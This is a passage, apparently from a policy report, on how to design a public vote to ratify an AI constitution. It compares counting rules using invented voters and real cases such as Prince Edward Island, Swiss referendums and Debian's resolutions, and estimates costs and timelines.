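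Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose keeping minority wordings in an AI constitution wherever people still disagree after informed discussion. The same body would draft both versions, because the minority's might otherwise be worse written. Those who train and deploy the model would decide how it handles the disagreement. A ballot option could not keep both wordings in this way, because the developer could choose whichever it liked after the vote. But organisers could publish the losing version of each family for use in a later vote.

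### Cost and audit trail

The following is a rough estimate for cutting 40 nominations with a random sample of 1,000 people.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for two days at $150 a day | $300,000 |
| Recruitment, staff and technical support | $250,000 |
| Summaries and translation, at $5,000 per nomination | $200,000 |
| Outside audit | $100,000 |
| Total | $850,000 |

This cost is less than 2 cents per voter in an electorate of 50 million, and under a tenth of the estimated cost of three rival drafting bodies. The work might take two months if the organisers recruit the sample while the eligibility test runs. An expert panel would be cheaper, but the savings would be small compared with the cost of the vote.

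The sample would not have time to read every full text, but each member could read 300-word summaries of all 40 nominations in about 50 minutes, then spend the rest of the two days on full texts and questions to the committees. Each committee should approve its own summary, and rival committees should be able to challenge it, because a bad summary could eliminate a nomination before most voters had heard of it.

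Organisers should publish the shortlisting rule, the number of places and the tie-breaking method before they see the nominations. Afterwards, they should publish enough information for outsiders to repeat the cut. Huang and colleagues set a useful precedent by publishing anonymised votes and the code used to create the constitution. For a ratification vote, the record should also include every nomination as submitted, the reasons for each rejection, and both originals of any merged text. If an AI model helped, organisers should record its version, its instructions and all its output, since a later version may give different answers.

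Beltoft and colleagues point out that nobody can audit a constitution for capture if it records only the winning positions. If the losing nominations were recorded too, an auditor could check whether the same group's nominations keep losing in successive rounds. The auditor could also rerun the cut with one place more or fewer, or with a different tie-break. If a nomination misses the ballot only because of a tie-break, the organisers should add a place for it.

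## Choosing the ballot and the counting rule

Letting other people add options to the menu doesn't by itself stop the drafter from steering the result. In the running example, M would beat every other option in a two-way vote, but S can still win with M on the ballot, depending on what voters may mark and how officials count the marks.

### One electorate, seven counts

The table uses the same 100 invented voters throughout. The first column of results is for a ballot with D, M and S, and the second is for the same ballot after a petition adds L.

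| Ballot and count | Winner with D, M, S | Winner with D, L, M, S | Drafter's gain with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark each, most marks win | M (39) | S (37) | 3 |
| One mark each, then a runoff between the top two | M (63 to 37) | S (55 to 45) | 3 |
| Ranking, with the last option eliminated each round | M (63 to 37) | L (63 to 37) | −1 |
| Ranking, with every pair compared | M | M | 0 |
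| Approval, if voters mark only their favourite | M (39) | S (37) | 3 |
| Approval, if they accept anything within 2 points | D (45) | L (63) | −1 |
| Approval, if they accept anything within 3 points | M (100) | M (100) | 0 |

When each voter marks one of three options, the 21 voters at 3 choose M because it is the nearest. Together with the 18 voters at 4, they give M 39 votes, against 37 for S and 24 for D, so M wins. When L joins the ballot, those 21 voters switch to it, M drops to 18, and S wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed and 63 voters still prefer M to S. This is vote splitting, and it gives a drafter who wants S to win a reason to pay for L's petition.

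A runoff is meant to prevent this by holding a second vote between the two leading options. But with four options on the ballot, the leaders are S and D, so M is eliminated in the first round. S then beats D by 55 to 45, as it did when the drafter wrote the ballot alone.

If voters rank the options, officials can eliminate the one with the fewest first choices and pass each of its votes to that voter's next choice. M goes out first with 18, and its votes bring L to 39. D goes out next with 24, and L beats S by 63 to 37. The drafter loses, but so does M, the pairwise winner, because few people rank it first even though many rank it second.

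Officials can also use the same rankings to work out which option would win each two-way vote. M wins all of its two-way votes, so it comes first whether or not L is on the ballot.

On an approval ballot, voters mark every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. The result depends on how readily voters accept options. If everyone marks only a favourite, S wins as before. If they accept any option within two points of their own position, L gets marks from the voters at 1, 3 and 4, 63 in total. M wins only if they accept any option within three points, because the 37 voters at 7 then mark it too.

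### Vote splitting in real referendums

Wagenaar's *Voting beyond vetoing* (2021) collects 106 national and territorial referendums with at least three options. In 62 percent of them, each voter marked one option and the option with the most votes won, although about half of these referendums also required the winner to get more than half the votes.

The default often benefited when voters who wanted change split between options. In the Cook Islands in 1994, most voters wanted parliamentary terms shorter than five years, but they divided between three years and four, and the five-year term stayed in place with 41.8 percent. In Andorra in 1982, about two-thirds voted for one of two forms of proportional representation in local elections, but neither form got more than half, and the existing system stayed in place with 32.8 percent.

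Vote splitting harms whichever side has more options on the ballot. It helped the default in these cases, but in the running example it helps the drafter, who has a single procedure while opponents can't agree on one.

Near-copies are easier to deal with than distinct neighbours. If someone adds a copy of M to the ballot with D, M and S, the 39 votes for M may split into 20 and 19, and S wins with 37. Under elimination, the weaker copy is eliminated and its votes pass to the other, so the copy does no harm. Nor does it do any in a pairwise count. L does more damage under elimination because it is a distinct option that the voters at 1 prefer to M.

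### Approval voting in St. Louis and Fargo

Two American cities have used approval ballots to elect officials. In the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor of St. Louis, before the city adopted them, the winner had 32 percent, ahead of rivals with 30 and 18 percent, according to MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*. Rasheen Aldridge, a city alderman, told The Beacon (2024) that interest groups used to encourage extra candidates to run to split an opponent's vote, and that this no longer worked once voters could mark several names. A drafter who sponsored L to weaken M would be using the same tactic.

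St. Louis adopted approval voting in November 2020 for a first round that sends two candidates to a final vote. Most voters seem to mark few names.

| First round | Candidates | Ballots | Marks per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.6 |
| March 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.4 |

The figures come from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) and *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). Unless many ballots were blank, the 2025 average of 1.4 marks per ballot means that at least 60 percent of voters marked only one candidate. In the running example, voters average 2.8 marks if they accept anything within three points and 1.8 if they accept anything within two. The St. Louis averages are therefore closer to the cases in which S or L wins than to the one in which M wins. However, people may be choosier about mayors than about policies, and the St. Louis voters knew that a second round would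 follow.

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018 after candidates had won seats on its city commission with small shares of the vote. Gall (2025), in *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, reports that winners had about 17 percent in 2018 and about 45 percent in 2024. Part of that rise is automatic, because voters who can mark more names will give most candidates more marks, so the rise isn't evidence that approval voting changed who won.

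The method's legal position has since weakened. North Dakota's governor vetoed a ban in 2023, but his successor signed one in April 2025 that covers both approval and ranked-choice voting (Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025)). Missouri's voters had approved a similar ban in November 2024, with an exception for St. Louis. In February 2026 the city's aldermen voted on a plan to ask residents whether to extend the method to special elections (City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 54 Votes In Session 2025-2026* (2026)).

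Missouri's ban on ranked-choice voting may apply to ballot issues as well as candidate elections. According to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment*, it gives each voter one vote "per issue or open seat", so someone could argue that it rules out an approval ballot in a referendum. Organisers of a ratification vote would need legislation that expressly authorises their counting rule, or a lawsuit could overturn the result.

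### What people do with different ballots

Wagenaar's survey experiments are the best evidence on how the form of a ballot changes votes on policies. In March 2020, she randomly assigned 3,445 people in the Netherlands to different ballots on motorway speed limits. Some chose among limits of 100, 120 and 130 km/h, with 130 as the default. Others chose among three schemes that don't fit on one scale, such as 100 km/h only at rush hour or only on certain roads.

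| Ballot for the three schemes | Average response |
|---|---|
| Mark every scheme you accept | 1.15 schemes marked |
| Rank the schemes you accept | 2.48 schemes ranked |
| Yes or no to each scheme | 2.21 schemes accepted |

The instructions for the first two ballots both asked which schemes people accepted, but people listed more than twice as many when they could rank them. Wagenaar suggests that voters are reluctant to mark a second choice if it will count as much as their first. For the plain speed limits, 48 percent marked 120 km/h on the approval ballot, while 83 percent of those who got a separate question about it said yes. The groups were randomly assigned, so a real difference of opinion between them is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

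The form of the ballot also changed which option led. On the approval ballot for the three schemes, the rush-hour limit came first with 44 percent. The limit on certain roads won on the ranked ballot, and it beat the rush-hour limit by 53 to 47 percent among people who saw only those two. Each group had only a few hundred people, so chance could explain part of these differences.

Voters accepted options more readily in Wagenaar's other survey. In the week before the 2018 Dutch referendum on an intelligence services law, she asked 1,671 people about four options: the new law, the old law, and two amended versions that she wrote herself. On average, they marked 2.1 options as acceptable. The version with the stricter safeguards was the first choice of only 35 percent, but 69 percent accepted it, and it won under every counting rule she tried. In the referendum itself, voters could only accept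 or reject the new law, and they narrowly rejected it.

People in this survey had followed a campaign and also answered a ranking question, which may have made them more willing to mark a compromise. But relying on an approval ballot for idealization procedures would be risky, because the average number of marks has ranged from 1.15 to 2.1. The order of the options might matter too. In the speed-limit experiment, 120 km/h led the approval vote when speeds were listed from lowest to highest, and 100 km/h led when the order was reversed. Neither change was statistically significant, but organisers can easily remove the risk by printing ballots in several orders.

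### The House of Commons says no eight times

In March 2019 Britain was about to leave the European Union, but its parliament had not agreed on how. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) held "indicative votes", in which they could vote yes or no on each of several plans. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* reports that MPs submitted 16 motions and the Speaker chose eight. None got a majority. UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) records that MPs voted on four motions on 1 April, and again none passed.

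| Plan | 27 March, yes to no | 1 April, yes to no |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264 to 272 | 273 to 276 |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268 to 295 | 280 to 292 |
| "Common Market 2.0" | 188 to 283 | 261 to 282 |
| Leave without a deal | 160 to 400 | Not selected |

Both times, the public vote got the most yes votes and the customs union lost by the smallest margin. The MPs had not agreed beforehand to choose a winner by either measure, so neither plan counted as the winner.

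MPs had also not settled what a no vote meant. The legal default was that Britain would leave without a deal on 12 April. The blog Offsetting Behaviour points out that every other plan had therefore lost to leaving without a deal, which MPs had rejected by 400 to 160. But an MP could vote against the customs union in the hope of something better later, without preferring to leave without a deal. In a ratification vote, each yes-or-no question should name the default, as in "Do you prefer M to the current document?"

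The plans also overlapped, since Parliament could have agreed to a customs union and then held a public vote on it. Similarly, a requirement that an outside body inspect the AI's conclusions could be added to almost any procedure. Organisers should ask voters about inspection separately, or make every nominator state whether their procedure includes it, so that it doesn't compete with procedures it could be part of.

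List and Spiekermann found that MPs agreed surprisingly well about the structure of the choice, and used that to identify possible paths to a majority. Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian proposed voting in rounds, with the least popular plan dropping out each time until two remained. They designed this for people who vote tactically, and it would help in the running example. Supporters of S can see that S will lose the last round to L, and they prefer M to L. If four of them vote for M in the first round, M has 22 votes to L's 21, L drops out, and M wins. An electorate of 50 million can't hold five votes in an evening, as MPs can. A single ranked ballot lets S's supporters do the same, though they would have to judge from opinion polls whether four votes in a hundred were enough.

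### Ranking five options in Prince Edward Island

In 2016 the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island asked its voters to rank five electoral systems, including the one it already used. Alan's *2016 Prince Edward Island Plebiscite on Democratic Renewal* gives the count for each round.

| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First past the post (default) | 11,567 | 13,108 | 14,466 | 15,869 |
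| Mixed-member proportional (MMP) | 10,757 | 11,153 | 12,780 | 19,418 |
| Dual-member proportional | 7,951 | 8,224 | 8,948 | Out |
| Preferential voting | 3,944 | 4,216 | Out | |
| First past the post plus leaders | 2,821 | Out | | |

If each voter had marked only a first choice, the default would have won with 31 percent. It led for three rounds, until dual-member proportional was eliminated and about three-quarters of its votes transferred to MMP. Supporters of proportional systems had split their first choices between the two, and ranking let their votes combine. The rounds don't show whether MMP was the pairwise winner, because officials never compared it directly with dual-member proportional. If dual-member proportional had been M, its elimination would have hidden that.

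Most people managed the ballot. According to Elections PEI's *2016 Annual Report of the Chief Electoral Officer*, 55 percent of voters ranked all five systems and 21 percent ranked only one. Officials rejected 317 of the 37,354 ballots. More than 90 percent of people voted online or by telephone, where the system prevented accidental errors, so most of the rejected ballots were probably among the 3,564 on paper. If so, up to 9 percent of paper ballots were rejected, a rate that organisers of a paper vote should take seriously.

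Short rankings can change the winner. If the 37 supporters of S rank nothing else, and officials treat the omitted options as tied for last, those voters no longer help M against L. L then beats M by 45 to 18 and wins the whole vote. If a fifth of them stop at S, as voters did on the island, M still beats L, but only by 47 to 45. A campaign to explain why second and third choices matter would therefore affect the result as well as the number of valid ballots.

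### The Swiss tie-break question

Switzerland gets most of the benefit of pairwise counting by asking voters three simple questions. When an initiative faces a counter-draft, voters say whether they prefer the initiative to existing law, whether they prefer the counter-draft to existing law, and which of the two should take effect if both pass. Under the law published on Fedlex, officials determine the majority separately for each question and disregard unanswered questions.

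In the running example with three proposals, L and M each pass by 76 to 24 and S passes by 55 to 45. The tie-break then has to compare the three with one another, and M wins because it beats both L and S. Asking voters for one favourite among the three would be simpler, but it would bring back vote splitting, with L getting 45 marks, S 37 and M 18.

A ballot with *n* proposals has a yes-or-no question on each proposal and a tie-break question for each pair. That makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tie-break questions, or one for two proposals, three for three and ten for five. Under the canton of Bern's rules, if three or more proposals pass, the one that wins the most tie-break questions takes effect. If proposals are level on wins, the one with the most votes in the tie-break questions takes effect.

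Long lists of questions also lead to mistakes. In Wagenaar's speed-limit experiment, under 1 percent of people contradicted themselves when they answered separate questions about two proposals on one scale. With three proposals that didn't fit on a scale, nearly 12 percent did, for example by rejecting one and then ranking it above another they had accepted. Idealization procedures are more like the second set of proposals. A ranking can't contain this kind of contradiction, and ranking five options answers all ten questions that compare two of them.

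In Switzerland, a constitutional change needs a majority of cantons as well as of voters, and the two can favour different proposals in the tie-break. When that happens, the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999) adds each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the higher total wins. A proposal with 48 percent of voters and 55 percent of cantons would beat one with 52 and 45. Organisers of a worldwide vote could use the same sum if they wanted both people and countries to count.

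### How tactical voters can exploit the tie-break

The weakness of the Swiss method is that a proposal must pass before it can enter the tie-break. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler 2009) describes a November 2004 cantonal vote on pay for state employees. Parliament wanted to replace automatic yearly rises with performance-based ones. Opponents petitioned for a compromise that kept half of the automatic rise.

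| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Parliament's law against the default | 109,812 to 102,796 for parliament's law |
| The compromise against the default | 106,832 to 104,144 for the default |
| Parliament's law against the compromise | 106,863 to 101,586 for the compromise |

Each option lost to one of the others. Parliament's law took effect because it was the only proposal to beat the default, although a majority preferred the compromise to it. The press blamed confused voters, but Bochsler thinks tactical voting is the likelier cause. His explanation fits the advice of right-wing parties, which told supporters to prefer the default to the compromise even though the compromise went halfway towards what they wanted. If just 1,345 of the people who voted no on the compromise had voted yes, it would have passed and then won the tie-break.

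S's supporters could do the same. If all 37 vote against L and M, each gets only 39 yes votes and fails. S is then the only proposal to pass, and the drafter's gain is again 3. At least 12 of D's supporters would have to vote for M, against their own preference, to prevent this.

Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024), in *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, see the same incentive to vote tactically in a 2010 national vote. They propose that the middle option should win whenever the three results form a cycle. They prove that if everyone votes honestly under this rule, no group of voters can do better by agreeing to vote differently. The middle option is normally the counter-draft, but four or five procedures that differ in several ways may have no obvious middle.

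A simple alternative for longer menus is to choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Suppose S's supporters rank D second to damage L and M. D now beats both by 61 to 39, S beats D by 55 to 45, and L and M each beat S by 63 to 37. The worst defeats are 63 votes against S, 61 against L and M, and 55 against D, so D wins. S's supporters end up with an option six points away instead of one three points away. No other ranking could make S win, because S always has 63 votes against it and L never has more than 61.

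Some voters can still gain by ranking dishonestly under this rule. If the 21 supporters of L rank M last, S beats M by 58 to 42, and L wins because its worst defeat, at 55, is the smallest. But if M's 18 supporters retaliate by ranking L last, S beats all three others and wins outright. Tactical voting among the moderates is therefore more dangerous than tactical voting by the drafter's allies, and groups that favour L or M have good reason to urge their supporters to rank honestly.

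### How often to expect a cycle

Cycles seem to be rare in ordinary politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025) examined 253 election polls in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle. Wagenaar found none in her surveys either, but she counts one among six national referendums that used the Swiss tie-break, and another occurred in Bern. The polls mostly concern parties that people have long placed from left to right, and respondents gain nothing by misstating their preferences to a pollster. Procedures for idealizing values are new and differ in several ways at once, so cycles could be more common in a vote on them than in the polls.

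Tyson conjectured in *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* that a pairwise winner would prevail in the House of Commons whatever the order of votes, but that in a cycle, whoever controlled the procedure would have much more power. MPs could keep voting and bargaining until they found a pairwise winner. Voters with a single ballot can't do that, as the victories for S have shown, so they need a counting rule that checks for a pairwise winner directly.

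When no option beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, any rule will choose a winner that a majority ranked below some other option. In the earlier cycle among P, Q and R, the worst defeats were 66, 67 and 67 votes, so P, with the smallest, would win by a single vote. Organisers should choose the rule for cycles before nominations open and publish the result of every pair so that people can see how close the vote was.

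### Majorities, turnout and a final vote

A rule that the winner needs a majority has no clear meaning until organisers specify which ballots or voters make up the total. In Prince Edward Island's vote, MMP's 19,418 votes were 55 percent of the ballots still in play in the last round, 52 percent of all valid ballots, and 19 percent of eligible voters. The vote was not binding, and the province's premier judged the result by the share of eligible voters. In his *Statement from Premier MacLauchlan regarding plebiscite*, he wrote that it was debatable whether the vote had produced a clear majority, since turnout was only 36.5 percent. He also noted that the default had led for the first three rounds, but this is not a valid objection because the count was designed to reunite supporters divided among the alternatives.

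Requiring a majority of first choices would defeat M, which has only 18. A better requirement is that more voters rank the winner above the default than below it. If organisers also set a minimum number of yes votes, they can count as a yes every ballot that ranks the winner above the default. MMP would have met a minimum of 15 percent of the electorate but not one of 25 percent.

Some ballots don't let voters choose directly between the winning option and the default. In 2012, Puerto Ricans rejected their current status in one question and chose among alternatives in another, which statehood won with 61 percent. Wagenaar calculates that this was only about a third of everyone who voted, and concludes that statehood would have lost to the current status in a direct vote. After a ballot like that, the winner should face the default in a final vote.

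A final vote after a pairwise count would repeat a comparison that voters have already made and create a new opportunity for tactical voting. Suppose the ballot includes a procedure at 8, which D would beat by 63 to 37. D's supporters could help that procedure reach the final vote and then defeat it there. A final vote would not stop S, because S beats D. The main advantage of a final vote is that critics could spend the months between the votes looking for a flaw like the one Cederborg found, but extending the eligibility test would give them the same time without a second polling day.

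### Choosing a rule and paying for it

The comparison below is for four procedures and the default.

| Rule | Work for each voter | Main weakness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | Choose one option | Vote splitting | None |
| Runoff | Choose one option, then vote again | A compromise may miss the second vote | A second polling day |
| Approval | Accept or reject five options | Depends on how many options people mark | Small |
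| Ranking with elimination | Rank up to five options | Drops compromises with few first choices | Education, software and audit |
| Ranking with pairwise count | Rank up to five options | Needs a rule for cycles | Education, software and audit |
| Swiss questions | Answer four yes-or-no questions and six tie-breaks | Rewards a tactical no | Longer ballots and more explanation |

Ranking with a pairwise count suits a ratification vote best. It takes voters no more effort than ranking with elimination, M wins if voters rank honestly and fully, and S's supporters can't make S win through their own tactics. The software project Debian has long used pairwise counts for its members' votes.

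A pairwise count is also easier to check. Under elimination, officials can't tell which option to eliminate first until they have totals from everywhere, so Prince Edward Island combined all its ballots in one electronic file before counting. With five options, each polling station can publish ten pairwise totals, and anyone can add them up. The result takes more explaining than a single percentage, but each part is a plain statement, such as "55 of 100 voters preferred M to L".

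Prince Edward Island's vote cost C$640,428, or C$6.25 per registered voter, which was less than its previous general election. Public education cost about 70 cents per voter, not counting staff pay, and an independent audit cost 56 cents. At the same rates, education would cost about C$35 million for an electorate of 50 million, and the audit would cost C$28 million. A runoff would require a second polling day, which would cost more than C$300 million at the full C$6.25 rate. The cost per person would probably be lower in a large electorate, which needs only one set of software and one audit team, but a runoff would still cost several times as much as teaching people to rank.

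## Combining the steps and testing whether the drafter still steers the result

Debian, a project in which about 1,000 volunteers make a free operating system, already combines open nomination, a pairwise count and a default that no proposer can change. Its members vote this way on general resolutions, which can set policy or overrule the project's leader. A ratification vote would need extra steps, because most voters would be new to the subject and a mistake could be permanent.

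### How Debian's members write their own ballot

Under the constitution of Debian (2022), a member needs five sponsors to put an option on the ballot, but the leader needs none. The first proposal opens a discussion of two to three weeks, and other members can add options during it. Each new or amended option keeps the discussion open for another week, up to the three-week maximum. If a proposer withdraws an option, other members can adopt it, so a deal with the proposer isn't enough to remove it from the ballot.

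Every ballot includes a default option, "None of the above", which nobody can amend or withdraw. Members rank as many options as they like. An option stays in the count only if more members rank it above the default than below it, and if those supporters meet a quorum of 1.5 times the square root of the membership, or 48 people out of 1,021. Because the quorum counts only supporters, opponents can't defeat an option by staying away. Officials then compare the remaining options in pairs. If the results form a cycle, they disregard the weakest defeats until one option is left.

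In 2019 Debian's members voted on how far to support alternatives to systemd, the program that starts the other software on most Linux computers. Debian's *General Resolution* (2019) lists seven options and who proposed them. The default at the time was "further discussion". In total, 425 people voted, about 42 percent of the members (Debian, 2019).

| Option, in order of finish | Proposer | Against the default | Against the winner |
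|---|---|---|---|
| B: systemd, but explore alternatives | Leader | 299 to 111 | |
| F: focus on systemd | Member | 307 to 110 | 185 to 207 |
| H: portability, without blocking progress | Member | 271 to 124 | 168 to 216 |
| D: other systems, without blocking progress | Member | 281 to 114 | 177 to 211 |
| G: portability and several implementations | Member | 216 to 168 | 145 to 240 |
| A: support for several systems is important | Leader | 225 to 166 | 131 to 243 |
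| E: support for several systems is required | Member | 173 to 214 | 104 to 286 |

Six of the seven options beat the default. A lone drafter could therefore have passed any of the six in a yes-or-no vote, including A, although members preferred B to A by 243 to 131. Even picking the option with the most votes against the default would have produced the wrong winner, since F got 307 and B got 299.

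The ballot also worked with near-copies on it. H combined the principles of G with most of the rules in D, and all three stayed on the ballot. Voters could therefore compare the combined text with both originals, which they cannot do when organisers replace two nominations with a merged one.

The leader, Sam Hartman, had written the winning option, B, and also controlled the date of the vote. Corbet (2021) reports in *Possible changes to Debian's decision-making processes* that Hartman called the vote as soon as he could, before some members thought their options were ready. Others tried to overrule him and failed. B beat everything on the ballot, but the count can't show whether it would have beaten an option that somebody was still writing.

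Debian's members changed the rules in January 2022. Russ Allbery, who proposed the change, argued in *General Resolution* (2021) that whoever started a resolution could use their control over timing to cut off rival options. His proposal introduced the current three-week limit and the automatic extensions. It also replaced "further discussion" with "None of the above", because the old default implied more than a rejection of the other options.

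Wouter Verhelst proposed a rival version with no fixed limit, in which each extension would be harder to get than the last. He argued that controversial votes need the most time, and that people will question a result if a relevant option was missing. Allbery's version won by 107 to 82, and both beat the default by more than seven to one. Either version would have taken control of the timing away from the first proposer. Organisers of a ratification vote could do the same by publishing the calendar in advance and extending it automatically, up to a limit, when a new option arrives late.

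### Why this is easier for Debian

Debian's members know the subject, and many of them could write an option themselves. They can find five sponsors on a mailing list, and the project already has a register of who may vote. If a resolution turns out badly, they can pass another within weeks.

The low threshold has not led to many votes. Debian's list shows six general resolutions between the leadership elections of 2017 and 2026. Some members once proposed requiring about 31 sponsors instead of five, but withdrew the proposal (Debian's *General Resolution* on sponsorship). In an electorate of 50 million, five sponsors would be no barrier, and an AI company would have far more to gain from a misleading option than a Debian member has.

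Reading the options is a burden even for experts. *GR 2019 002* (2019), a blog post about the systemd vote, describes reading every option before ranking all eight. But a mailing-list message by Verhelst (2022) quotes another Debian member, Marc Haber, who found the text of the rule change too long to read. If a Debian member finds a few pages of voting rules too long, most of the public will not read several complete procedures for idealizing values. A mass vote therefore needs a shortlist and good summaries, which Debian can manage without.

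### One procedure for the AI vote

The steps below run roughly in order, and each makes up for a weakness in another.

| Step | What it makes up for | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the default and the eligibility criteria | A developer could make the default worse before the ballot | Whoever writes the criteria can shut out a rival |
| Commission three rival drafts | Petitioners may lack experts and access to the AI | All three bodies may leave out the same option |
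| Open a petition window | The drafting bodies' omissions | An advantage for organised groups, and a long list |
| Have a random sample and an assembly shortlist | Signatures measure organisation more than support | Teachers and summaries can influence the members |
| Hold a ranked vote with a pairwise count | The shortlist may contain near-copies | More reading, and a need for a rule on cycles |
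| Hold a final vote against the default | The eligibility test may have missed a flaw | Delay, cost and a chance to vote tactically |

The random sample and the assembly should have different powers. The assembly would meet when the drafting bodies publish their outlines and could ask for an option that all of them had left out. After the petitions closed, a separate sample of 1,000 voters would rank the eligible nominations, and a published rule would turn the rankings into a shortlist. The assembly could then restore one nomination that the sample had cut but could not remove any.

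If the default is on the ranked ballot, a final vote is optional and worth holding only if critics find a serious flaw after the count. New Zealand needed a final vote on its flag because the first vote covered only the new designs, according to the Electoral Commission's *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag*.

These steps give the pairwise winner, M, several ways onto the ballot, but it still has to pass every check. A drafting body might write M, petitioners might nominate it, or the assembly might ask for it. If each route independently fails 30 percent of the time, all three fail only 2.7 percent of the time. But if the eligibility test and the shortlist each wrongly remove M 10 percent of the time, it reaches voters only 79 percent of the time. A similar fourth route would raise that to 80 percent.

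Second opinions on exclusions would help more. At the invented rates used earlier, requiring two of three panels to agree before rejecting M as unclear would cut that error to 2.8 percent. If the assembly restored M half the time after the sample cut it, the shortlist's error would fall to 5 percent. With both changes, M would reach voters 90 percent of the time. Organisers with money to spare should therefore spend it on checking exclusions before paying for a fourth drafting body.

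### Months and money

The estimates below are for an electorate of 50 million, in US dollars at rough exchange rates. In the low version, petitioners start work from the drafting bodies' outlines. In the high version, they wait for the finished texts, and there is also a final vote.

| Step | Months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default, criteria and eligibility tests | 2 to 3 | $1 million to $10 million |
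| Rival drafts, before petitions open | 3 to 9 | $10.5 million to $21 million |
| Petitions | 13 | $2.5 million to $20 million |
| Sample and assembly | 3 to 5 | $2 million to $7 million |
| Campaign and ranked vote | 3 to 5 | $130 million to $219 million |
| Final vote | 0 to 4 | $0 to $219 million |
| Total | 24 to 39 | $146 million to $496 million |

The eligibility tests take place during the petition window, so the first row's months cover only preparation. That row is a guess, as are the three months for a short campaign. The petition costs, which the committees would pay themselves, assume 10 to 40 petitions with 50,000 signatures each. The low figure for the ranked vote combines the cost per voter of New Zealand's first flag vote with Prince Edward Island's rates for education and auditing. The high figure uses Prince Edward Island's full cost per voter.

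New Zealand's whole flag process cost NZ$21.8 million, according to the NZ Herald, or about US$4 per registered voter, which is within the $3 to $10 estimated here. Cook Islands News' *New Zealanders say no to flag change* (2016) reports that it took 17 months, even though nobody had to collect signatures to enter a design. Some of those involved thought even that process was too elaborate. In The Spinoff's look back ten years later, one complained of "too much process" and said that parliament could simply have changed the law.

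Opening the menu accounts for only 11 or 12 percent of the estimated total cost. Most of the money goes to polling the public, which a yes-or-no vote on a lone drafter's proposal would also require. The extra time is a much bigger drawback than the extra money.

### What may change in two years

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, horizons would grow about 100-fold in 24 months and 1,800-fold in 39. Public models already reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A 100-fold increase would raise that maximum to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

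Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even the low version of the timetable would end in December 2028 if it started now.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks AI can do in real work are much shorter than such extrapolations imply. At 80 percent success, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research work. If AI improved as fast at real work as on the benchmark, closing that gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam finds that it is improving more slowly at real work, so the delay could be longer. These figures make a two-year procedure look less hopeless, but the AI of 2028 may still differ from the one the drafters tested.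 Checkers should therefore repeat the workability and safety tests on the newest model shortly before the vote.

Waiting can also strengthen the drafter. D's text might stay the same while the AI that follows it becomes far more powerful, and voters might come to see D as more dangerous. A company could then use urgency much as Oregon's school officials used the threat of closure.

### An interim decision with an end date

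Because time is short, Landemore would adopt an interim text and let slower assemblies replace it. A ratification vote could do something similar without leaving the first text to AI companies' chatbots. The drafting bodies could each write a short interim procedure during the three months they spend on their outlines. After two months of checks, a random sample could study the texts for two months and choose one. Including the two months of preparation, that would take nine months.

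The interim menu should contain only procedures that people can inspect and reverse. In the running example, only L would qualify, because people can't check S's conclusions and M takes too long. A representative sample would choose L over D by 76 to 24.

L is one point from the median voter and D is three. Leaving D in force for 24 months would total 72 point-months of distance from the median voter's position. Replacing it with L after nine months would cut that to 42. This measure is crude, since harm from a powerful AI may not add up evenly over time, but it shows that an imperfect interim choice can be much better than waiting.

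A sample of 1,000 can't give a text the authority that a public vote can, and an interim text may be hard to remove once companies have built products around it. The interim text should therefore expire on a fixed date, such as six months after the planned vote, unless voters approve it. If it expires, D would return. Since a developer that preferred D could gain by delaying the vote, an outside body should control the schedule.

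L should also appear on the main ballot, so that S would not win if M failed to qualify.

The winner of the main vote needs a review date too, because voters can't foresee how a much more capable AI will apply it. Two years would leave time to repeat the low version of the timetable. Anyone should be able to submit nominations for the review, since a lone drafter can use a series of amendments to move the result far from what voters first approved.

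### Ranking the options that voters never saw

An outside judge, such as a court or an international panel, could test whether the drafter still had too much influence. The most useful test would ask a new random sample to rank every eligible nomination, including those cut from the shortlist, and compare the sample's pairwise winner with the official winner. The judge should recruit the sample independently of the organisers, at a cost of perhaps $850,000.

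Suppose D, L, M and S are all eligible in the running example, and the sample mirrors the electorate.

| Official ballot | Official winner | Sample's winner | Sample's vote between them | Drafter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, S | S | M | 63 to 37 for M | 3 |
| D, L, S | L | M | 55 to 45 for M | −1 |
| D, M, S | M | M | | 0 |
| D, L, M, S | M | M | | 0 |

The official result was wrong in the first two cases, but it helped the drafter only in the first. In the third, leaving L off the shortlist did no harm. The test therefore distinguishes a cut that changed the result from one that only shortened the ballot.

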